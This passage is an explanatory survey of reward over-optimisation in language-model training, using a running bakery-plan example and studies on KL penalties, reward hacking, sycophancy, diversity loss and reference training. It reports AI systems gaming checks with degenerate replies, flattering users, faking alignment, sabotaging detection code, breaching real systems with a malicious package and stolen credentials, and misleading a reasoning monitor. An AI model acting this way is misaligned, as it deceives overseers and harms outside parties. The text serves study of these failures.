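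The right strength for the penalty, β, is also hard to predict. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to continue movie reviews, using a classifier's score for positive sentiment as the reward. Without a penalty, the model reached nearly the highest possible scores, but a judge model rated the naturalness of its reviews close to zero. With β = 0.1, the judge gave 0.94 for success and 0.73 for naturalness, the best combination. The scores came closest to those of human reviews at β = 0.3. The researchers found both values of β by training many versions of the model.

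Early stopping requires less training, because one run produces many candidate models. The developer needs a measure other than the proxy score to choose among them, such as people's judgements of new replies. If people judge 200 replies at each checkpoint, the measured share of good replies has a standard error of about three percentage points. That is usually precise enough to distinguish the bakery model's peak of 0.66 from 0.54, but not from 0.65.

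### Passing the check without answering the question

A similar failure occurs with scorers much simpler than a reward model. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied IFBench, a test that adds requirements to ordinary requests, such as including exactly five numbers. A program checks whether the reply meets the requirement, but not whether it answers the request.

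Three judge models gave an answer from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent large model, an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. The program that checked this requirement gave the response full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00.

Using such a program as a training reward makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five versions of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and a KL coefficient of only 0.001. On average, the IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model had newly learned to meet the requirements, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it had already met them.

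One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The starting model's explanation met the requirement, and the judge rated it 7. After training, the model replied only "config", which also met the requirement, and the judge rated it 1.

If the two replies scored equally, the exact optimum under a KL penalty would keep their starting proportions, as it did for the bakery explanations. But a penalty of 0.001 does little to preserve those proportions, and a very short reply is an easy way to avoid repeating words.

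Yoon and colleagues describe the omission using Bayes' rule. For a request x and requirements c, the probability of a response y satisfies

p(y|x, c) ∝ p(c|y, x) × p(y|x)

The reward uses the program as a proxy for the first factor, whether the response meets the requirements. It leaves out the second, how likely the response is given only the request.

The obvious remedy is to reward that likelihood. The researchers tried adding a bonus of 0.1 × e^ℓ for responses that met at least one requirement. Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the response when it sees only the request. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and includes CALIF, the correction they eventually proposed.

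| Reward | IFBench score | Answer quality | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Program's score | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Program's score plus likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without its lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without its upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

The likelihood bonus made quality worse than the program's score alone did. The model learned to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its replies more than tripled in length, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which increased the bonus only from about 0.02 to 0.05. This very small part of the reward was enough to ruin the replies, even though the program's score can be as high as 1.

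CALIF aims to keep a response's likelihood within a range instead of maximising it. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with the requirements and another to the request alone. The average log-probability of the first response sets the lower limit and that of the second sets the upper limit, both computed given the request alone. During training, a response below the range gets only the program's score, and one inside it also gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets any requirement. A response above the range gets 0, even if it meets every requirement.

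Across the five versions, CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.64 and raised quality slightly, to 4.59. The IFBench gain was less than half the gain from the program's score alone, but more of it came from real answers. CALIF also improved 40 of 45 results on three other instruction-following tests, while the program's score improved 14.

A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same balance. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen3-1.7B's quality returned to 3.98, but its IFBench score was 23.00, barely higher than before training.

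CALIF depends on the starting model already answering the request well. In the bakery case, the starting model usually writes praise, so praise would often set the limits. The method is better suited to protecting existing quality during training than to correcting a fault in the starting model's usual replies.

### Correcting for length can create another shortcut

Scorers and training data often favour long responses. Li and colleagues, for example, found that using a reward model led to responses of 710 words. Some methods related to DPO, including SimPO, therefore divide a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. Training raises this average for preferred responses and lowers it for rejected ones.

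Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that this correction introduces a new shortcut. The later parts of a coherent text tend to be easier for a model to predict. Suppose the first 20 tokens of a flattering reply have an average log-probability of −1.5 and the next 80 have an average of −0.5, so the average for the whole reply is −0.7. Ending the reply after 20 tokens would lower the average to −1.5 without making the text more honest.

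Training can meet its objective by making the model end bad responses early, without teaching it why they are bad. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that length and predictability are linked for some responses. They support this with data from two base models whose uncertainty per token fell as responses became longer. This makes such early endings possible, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them.

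Their remedy adds a penalty based on the probability of the end marker:

λ × P(end marker at the response's final position) × max(0, target length − response length)

The target is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. If that length is 100 tokens, a 20-token response gets a penalty of 80λ times the probability of stopping there, and the longest response gets none.

A Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained with the full method won 60.29% of comparisons on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended requests. Its win rate fell to 52.17% after correcting for response length, so some of its advantage seems to have come from longer responses. The method also changes how preferred and rejected responses are grouped during training, so these results can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

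A model can also exploit properties other than length. In the 2024 study of DPO and related methods, adding a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### When the score rewards flattery

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that too much training on such scores can make models verbose, sycophantic or rigid, even when no measurement detects reward hacking. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented example.

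The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

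This failure can be worse than the one in the first bakery table. If a score based on user approval gives the praise 1, each explanation 0.5 and the insult 0, the best model explains the rent only 26% of the time at β = 1 and 18% at β = 0.5. True desirability falls from the start, so there is no good place to stop. A KL penalty only slows the decline, and the developer has to change the score to prevent it.

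OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, and the trial measured approval through signals similar to those that had influenced training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users.

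The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and allow issues such as hallucination, deception and personality to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let volunteers test some models before release. These measures address the gaps OpenAI identified, but the two posts don't include data on how well the measures work.

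### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In these examples, the damage stays close to the behaviour that the score rewards. Work at Anthropic found that it can spread much further (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks. One trick made the program exit with a success code before the tests could fail.

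The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave more on tests of unrelated misconduct that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning that showed an intention to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

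Ordinary safety training on conversations only partly helped. The model then behaved well in conversations, but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. Three other measures were effective:

- Preventing the model from cheating in the first place.
- Using more varied prompts in safety training.
- Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting.

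With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that a model which cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that telling it cheating is allowed weakens that association. Inoculation therefore limits the side effects of a faulty score but doesn't correct the score.

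These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks. But they are a reason for developers to test behaviour well beyond what the score covers.

### Repairing the score

A KL penalty and early stopping limit how much damage a faulty score can do. Other remedies change the score itself.

Averaging the scores from several scorers can correct an error in one of them. Suppose the first scorer gives the insult 1.5, while a second gives it 0.2 and agrees with the first about everything else. The insult's average is then 0.85, lower than the explanations' score of 1, so stronger optimisation now removes insults instead of favouring them. This works only if the second scorer doesn't share the first one's error. If both gave the insult 1.5, the average would also be 1.5, and optimisation would still favour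 insults.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues say that such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

Yoon and colleagues tested a judge model as a second scorer alongside their program. A response earned a bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one requirement and the judge rated it above a threshold. With Tülu 3 8B, using a judge based on a 30-billion-parameter model gave an answer quality of 5.43, compared with 5.23 for CALIF, but CALIF did better on the other ten measures. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in reasoning mode, the same judge gave a quality of 5.32, compared with 4.95 for CALIF. The quality ratings may favour the models trained with the judge, because the reward and the final evaluation used the same written instructions.

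As training changes the model's replies, the developer can sample new ones and use them to retrain the reward model. By β = 0.5, a sample of 200 bakery replies would contain about 40 insults, up from eight at the start. Comparisons from that sample would give the reward model far more evidence that people prefer explanations to insults, and training could then continue with the corrected score. Each retraining requires new human labels, which the developer has to collect before insults dominate.

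Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for such errors in advance. To find bad responses with high scores, they use a model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each step, the software chooses from the model's most probable next tokens one that is fairly likely and also raises the reward. The same process in reverse finds good responses with low scores. They add these responses, correctly labelled, to the original comparisons and retrain the reward model.

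In tests on two safety datasets, the retrained reward models were on average less affected when another model changed the test responses by adding padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. Their accuracy on unchanged responses held up. The labels may be wrong, because they are based on which model wrote the response rather than on a person's judgment. The researchers suggest adding human labels to improve them.

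**Aiming for a reference's score.** A developer with reference responses can reward the model for matching their scores instead of getting the highest score possible. Rita and colleagues replace the reward with

−(score of the model's response − score of the reference response)²

The flawed bakery scorer gives the expert's reference a score of 1, so all three explanations get a new reward of 0, while the insult gets −0.25 and the praise −1. The insult is now penalised for its excessive score. The table gives the model's true desirability with each version of the score.

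| β | Flawed score | Average with a second scorer | Aiming for the reference's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Rita and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using one reward from a preference model and another for brevity. The human-preferred reference summaries averaged about 40 tokens and a preference score of 4.14. Their method's summaries averaged 39.4 tokens and a score of 4.23, without any tuning of the balance between the two rewards. A weighted sum of the two rewards came about as close to the references on a judge's ratings, but only after the researchers searched for the right weight.

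DPO had a different effect on this task, making the model's summaries longer. Rita and colleagues first trained a model on the reference summaries with supervised fine-tuning, after which its summaries averaged 44 tokens. They then trained it with DPO, and the average grew to about 70 tokens after 200 steps and 128 after 4,000. Stopping at step 200 kept the judge's ratings fairly close to those of the references, but the summaries were already too long.

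Whether such a remedy is needed depends on the scorer. When Rita and colleagues maximised the preference score without a KL penalty, the summaries were long but the judge still rated them highly, possibly because the reward model was good. On the movie reviews, the same approach made the text unnatural.

Aiming for a reference's score also fails when a bad response happens to get the same score. The method penalises any response that the scorer correctly rates above the reference, so a mediocre reference limits how much the model can improve.

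## What can a score of single responses not detect?

Suppose the bakery developer removes every error from the scorer, so that it gives 1 to each reply that explains the rent and 0 to every other. Training on this score can still leave faults in the model. The developer scores a limited number of replies, one at a time, on prompts chosen in advance, and some faults don't show up under those conditions.

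### Rare failures

Suppose the trained model still praises the plan and omits the error once in 10,000 replies. Its expected desirability is 0.9999 out of a possible 1. If the developer draws 1,000 replies, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the failure. The developer would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if a million users submit such plans, about 100 of them will get a reply that omits the error about the rent.

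Rare failures are also slower to correct. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the policy gradient directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when training samples it. With groups of eight replies, about one group in 1,250 would contain a failure. Even the exact gradient for the failure's logit is only −0.0001, compared with −0.216 for the praise at the start of training.

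One remedy is to replace the overall average score with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the worst fraction α of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this measure. If α is 0.001 for the bakery model, one in ten of these responses is a failure and the CVaR is 0.9. If α is 0.0001, all of them are failures and the CVaR is 0.

This objective reveals the fault, but training on it requires generating many replies. A developer who keeps only the worst 0.1% of replies discards 999 of every 1,000, and most batches of 1,000 contain no failure to learn from. Zhao and colleagues add that putting more weight on low scores usually reduces average performance.

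Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the failures. The second model is trained to produce low-scoring responses more often than the main model does, while still favouring responses the main model is likely to write. In the bakery example, dividing the main model's probability of every good reply by 10,000, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, would make about half of the second model's replies failures. RePULSe then trains the main model to make these failures less likely, alongside ordinary training on the average score.

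Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a small model completing "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly, then made almost no further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward. It also gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs in two chat models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters.

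RePULSe needs roughly twice as many samples per update. In settings where the main model was still improving, RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that had made more updates. In the chat experiments, "bad" meant a reward below a threshold, so the method depends on the scorer giving low rewards to the failures that RePULSe finds.

Reference matching is no better at detecting rare failures. If a model otherwise matches a perfect set of references but writes something else once in 10,000 replies, its loss is only 0.0001 nats above the minimum.

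However, fine-tuning can help a developer collect failures to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to sample a model's unwanted behaviours efficiently. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which draws responses until it has enough examples of the behaviour and then fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. The baseline still needs many responses when the behaviour is very rare, since collecting 100 failures from the bakery model would take about a million replies.

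A developer can also forecast failures that a small test would miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each query produces a given behaviour (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

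### Loss of variety

A model that always gives the plain explanation has the same perfect score as one that sometimes uses a list. To measure the difference, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C = Σ π(y|x)²

Its inverse, 1/C, is the number of equally likely responses that would collide equally often. The table applies this to models from earlier sections.

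| Bakery model | Expected desirability | Collision probability | Effective number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.36 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Starting model with bad replies removed | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Policy gradient without a KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Perfect matching of one reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No fixed score for single replies can have the collision probability as its average. A model that always gives the plain explanation has a collision probability of 1, so that reply would need a score of 1, and so would the list for the same reason. A model that gives each reply half the time would then have an average score of 1, but its collision probability is 0.5.

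*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how outputs can become alike during training without the usual measurements showing it. The reward rises, the KL divergence settles, and each output scores well.

The most detailed recent measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They drew 16 responses to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, across 15 tasks. They measured diversity as the distance in meaning between responses, calculated from numerical representations of the text. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

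| Training path | Reference matching | DPO | Reward training | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Reference matching caused the largest loss in both paths that used it. The Think references came from only two other models, which is probably why that loss was so large. The Instruct references came from more sources, but Instruct training started from the Think model after reference matching, so the −38 includes some recovery from the earlier loss.

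RL-Zero applied reward training directly to the base model. It kept most of the variety, perhaps partly because it changed the model less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

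Reward training can still sharply reduce a model's diversity. On the school mathematics problems, the reward stage lowered the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

Some loss of variety is desirable. Removing the bad bakery replies lowers the effective number from 2.3 to 1.8 but keeps every good one. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it came from good responses becoming less varied. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics and under 10% on one programming test, although the correct programs had also become more alike by a measure of code structure.

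Word counts can miss a loss of variety in meaning. In story writing, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, it lost 78% of its variety of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues caution that such measures can't show which viewpoints have disappeared.

References from many people can instead make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a respondent's demographic group, and the model chose one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision probabilities (the chance that two sampled answers match) 1.6 to 2.9 times those of real respondents. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median was within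 10% of the human level on every survey.

Smaller training sets sometimes moved models further from human variety. One model's median collision probability started close to the human level, but early in training it rose to 2.22 times that level on one survey. The same researchers found that training on human-written programs also moved the models towards human variety, including two that had started out too varied.

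Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of a target p and a model q differ by at most √KL(p‖q). A model within 0.01 nats of its references therefore has a collision probability within 0.1 of theirs. At 1 nat, the bound is uninformative because it equals 1, and any two probabilities differ by at most 1. Equal collision probabilities don't guarantee the same opinions, because a population split 70 to 30 on a question has the same collision probability as one split 30 to 70.

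Reference matching can therefore preserve variety better than a single-response score if the developer has many references from the right population. With one reference per prompt, or references from one or two models, it can do worse.

### Scores for sets of responses

A developer can instead score several responses together. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a set's average reward by a measure of its variety. To measure variety, a judge model groups the responses by reasoning strategy. Training draws a batch of responses, forms smaller sets from it and scores each set. A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

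Suppose the bakery model samples four replies: two plain explanations, one list and one copy of the praise. Training then scores every pair. Variety is 1 if the two replies are of different kinds and 0 if they are the same kind. The last column uses a gate, so a pair scores only if both replies explain the rent.

| Reply | Advantage from single scores | Average score × variety | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
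| Each plain explanation | +0.25 | −0.08 | 0 |
| The list | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| The praise | −0.75 | −0.08 | −0.33 |

Without the gate, the praise gets the same advantage as a plain explanation because it adds variety. Orney and colleagues want unsuccessful but unusual attempts to earn some credit, since in mathematics a promising strategy may fail at first. On mathematics tests, their method raised the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts by up to 20%. A developer trying to remove flattery has less reason to give unsuccessful responses credit for being unusual.

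*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only in responses above a quality threshold, because a model could otherwise earn the reward with irrelevant or malformed text. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* combines a quality reward with a learned measure of differences in meaning. On five benchmarks, this improved both quality and novelty compared with training on quality alone.

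*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) asks the model for several distinct answers in one response and rewards it according to how many are correct, so separate responses don't have to be scored together. This works well for questions with a known set of answers. It is less suitable when the user wants a single answer, as a bakery owner who needs a warning probably does.

### Unequal treatment of groups

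Suppose half the bakery plans come from men and half from women. One model explains the rent to 95% of each group, and another explains it to 99% of the men and 91% of the women. Both have an expected desirability of 0.95, and no single reply from the second model shows that it treats women worse.

The developer can find the difference by averaging the scores separately for each group, much as FORGE's bias measure compares toxicity across groups. This works best with pairs of plans that are identical except for the owner's name or stated sex, because real plans from different groups may also differ in other ways. With 200 independent replies per group, a gap of eight percentage points would stand out. Reliably detecting a gap between 96% and 94% would take about 1,900 per group.

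Matching reference responses does not reliably prevent unequal treatment either. If the people who write the references explain errors more carefully to men, the model will learn to do the same. A developer could use the same reference for both versions of each plan, but could also add a penalty for unequal treatment to a score.

### Settings missing from training

If the training prompts contain only first messages, expected desirability doesn't measure how the model responds when the owner insists that the rent figure is right. If each reply were independent, a model that repeats its warning after 95% of objections would hold its position through ten objections only about 60% of the time.

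Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that such gaps can be serious. In a September assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

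Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

In one follow-up experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 near points where it had taken harmful actions and inserted a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A test that scored only the next response would have made the reminder look much more effective than it was over a longer task.

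Tests before release also failed to show how much a training decision mattered. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that taught appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Employees found another version, trained without those tasks, more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake.

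In a later experiment, it trained an intermediate version of the model on a broader set of such tasks. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Reward training could therefore reduce the fault once developers included suitable situations.

Anthropic has since added a test modelled on the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't estimate behaviour in normal use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they described some part of the environment as fake, and it was in fact a simulation.

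Reference matching has the same gap, since a reference response to a first message doesn't show what to do after ten objections. With either objective, the developer needs held-out prompts of a different kind from the training prompts, and audits that continue for many turns. Anthropic plans tests with thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several models working together.

Developers can also look for changes that nobody thought to test. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) compare responses from successive stages of training. A language model proposes plain descriptions of what is changing, and the software keeps those that best explain the part of the reward still unaccounted for. In a case study of safety training, they found that a model was becoming more willing to discuss illegal acts. The method can detect a change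 only if it appears in responses to the prompts used.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose every plan used in training contains the same rent error. One model compares the rent with the lease, while another marks the rent as wrong whenever the plan contains the word "bakery". Their replies could be identical, so even a perfect scorer would give both models a score of 1. A bakery plan with the correct rent would reveal the difference, because the second model would still mark the rent as wrong.

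Anthropic found a related problem in Mythos 5's training. In one example, the model's reasoning concluded that the correct answer was 7, but the model gave 6 because it predicted that the answer key had 6. A scorer that checks only the final answer would reward this whenever the model guessed the key correctly. A classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of training episodes for reasoning that tried to justify violating a known constraint. In 42% of those, the argument was that the tests would not check for the violation.

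Reading a model's reasoning can reveal such cases, but the stated reason may not be what determines its actions. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of the Mythos 5 incident just before the model committed to publishing the package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45%. Its claim to be in a simulation therefore doesn't seem to fully explain its actions, although a direct statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

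The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Optimising a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

Internal activations offer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in sentences and another that compares them with the activations that usually precede particular words. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. But the first tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more. For the bakery model, a simpler check is to change one figure in the plan and see whether the reply changes as it should.

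A reference can include good reasons as well as a good answer. Training on it makes the model more likely to write those reasons, but the loss doesn't test whether they determine the model's answer. A reference can also have qualities that the score doesn't measure. The bakery expert might show the arithmetic, admit uncertainty about the lease and suggest asking the landlord. A score for explaining the rent isn't any higher for these additions, while reference matching teaches the model all of them, along with any bad habits in the expert's writing.

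## When is it better to train on a reference response?

Take a harder version of the bakery plan, which gives the rent per square metre on one page and the floor area on another. Suppose the starting model notices the missing rent only once in 1,000 replies. Even with a perfect scorer, the chance that a GRPO group of eight contains a good reply is

1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.8%

In the other 99.2% of groups, every reply scores 0 and the model learns nothing about the rent. The developer has to generate about 1,000 replies on average to find one good one. The model gets the original plan right 36% of the time, so 97% of groups for that plan contain both good and bad replies.

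Training on a reference response is better when the model rarely writes a good reply, because the reference supplies the missing behaviour directly, whether or not the model would ever have written it. If a good reply has a probability of 0.001, the developer must sample 693 replies for an even chance of getting one. Even the exact policy gradient, with one logit per response, pushes the good reply's logit up by only 0.001, compared with 0.999 if the developer uses that reply as a reference. A KL penalty also limits the correction: at β = 0.5, the optimal model explains the original error 81% of the time but the hidden one only 0.7% of the time.

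An experiment in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, by Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), fits this calculation. They trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, the text it writes before an answer. One instruction was to write the reasoning in JSON, a structured data format. The model did so in 0% of test responses before training, and still 0% after GRPO with a reward for compliance. Four methods that trained on compliant text raised the rate to between 66% and 95%.

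However, a measured success rate of 0% before training doesn't prove that training on a score will fail. The starting model also scored 0% on keeping to a word limit, and GRPO raised that to 65%. Each instruction had about 300 test responses, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would have a 74% chance of failing all 300. Yakovleva and colleagues don't explain why JSON stayed at 0%. Before training, a developer can sample a few thousand responses to check whether any succeed.

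### Exact wording, poor scorers and costly samples

Suppose every reply about a business plan must end with a fixed 40-token legal notice. A program can check the notice perfectly, but if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, it will write the full notice about once in a trillion replies, so training on scores will almost never have a correct reply to reward. Teacher forcing on a reference response trains all 40 tokens from the first step. The usual objections to reference matching mostly don't apply here, because no other wording deserves credit and every token matters.

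Training on references is also safer when the only available scorer gives higher scores to responses with the fault, as the score based on user approval did. If only a few references contain a mistake, a model that imitates them will make it rarely, whereas strongly optimising a faulty score can make the mistake the model's usual response.

In 2020, Pang and He, in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, treated the lack of a good scorer as the normal situation. They argued that letting a model try new responses had limited benefit, because no reward function could reliably recognise good text that differed from the reference. Their method, GOLD, therefore trains only on references but gives them rewards. It treats them as off-policy data, meaning text from a writer other than the model in training. Each reference token contributes

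π(token) × Q × ∇log π(token)

The first factor gives more weight to tokens the current model is likely to write. Q is the sum of the rewards for a token and the next few after it. In the version that worked best for question writing, each token's reward was the probability given to it by a model trained with ordinary reference matching.

On a task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD raised a small network's BLEU score from 14.23 to 16.10, and human raters preferred GOLD's output more often. But the network's perplexity on unseen references rose from 29 to 158, which means it gave some human-written questions very low probability.

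GOLD trains on fixed references and avoids sampling, but it can't reinforce a good response that isn't among them. Reward rectification later used the same first factor, and both methods give little weight to the unfamiliar words that introduce the rent. Pang and He could limit this by setting a minimum weight of up to 0.2. Today's reward models and judges weaken Pang and He's case against exploration, but only where their scores are reliable.

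Sampling can also take too much computing. Yakovleva and colleagues used two computing nodes per run, one of them just to generate responses. Those responses were single answers to set questions, whereas an AI agent may work on one task for hours. If each attempt takes 10 hours, a group of eight uses 80 hours of computing before the first update. One recorded success could serve as a reference instead, although someone still has to produce it.

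### Facts the model does not know

A reference response can supply a fact the model lacks, such as the rate of a tax on commercial rent that a town introduced after the model's initial training. Even a perfect scorer could confirm the rate only if the model happened to guess it. But training on unfamiliar facts can damage the model's existing knowledge.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They counted a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2-S model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions, in percent, closely followed

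accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown, accuracy is about 41% when the model has learned only the known half and about 36% when it has learned all of them.

Stopping after five to ten passes through the data avoided most of the harm, but mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Stopping early therefore doesn't help a developer who needs the model to know the tax rate. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning.

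*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for facts about individuals. Fine-tuning damaged old knowledge faster than the model acquired new knowledge, and mixing in old facts helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes adding a few known facts late in training.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues later found a more effective remedy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed high when they left the unknown facts out.

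The researchers reduced the fall to about two points with a form of self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, with a penalty on the KL divergence between its token predictions and the copy's. The model still learned almost as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also limited the damage, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. That makes it an option for developers who want only a new format or style.

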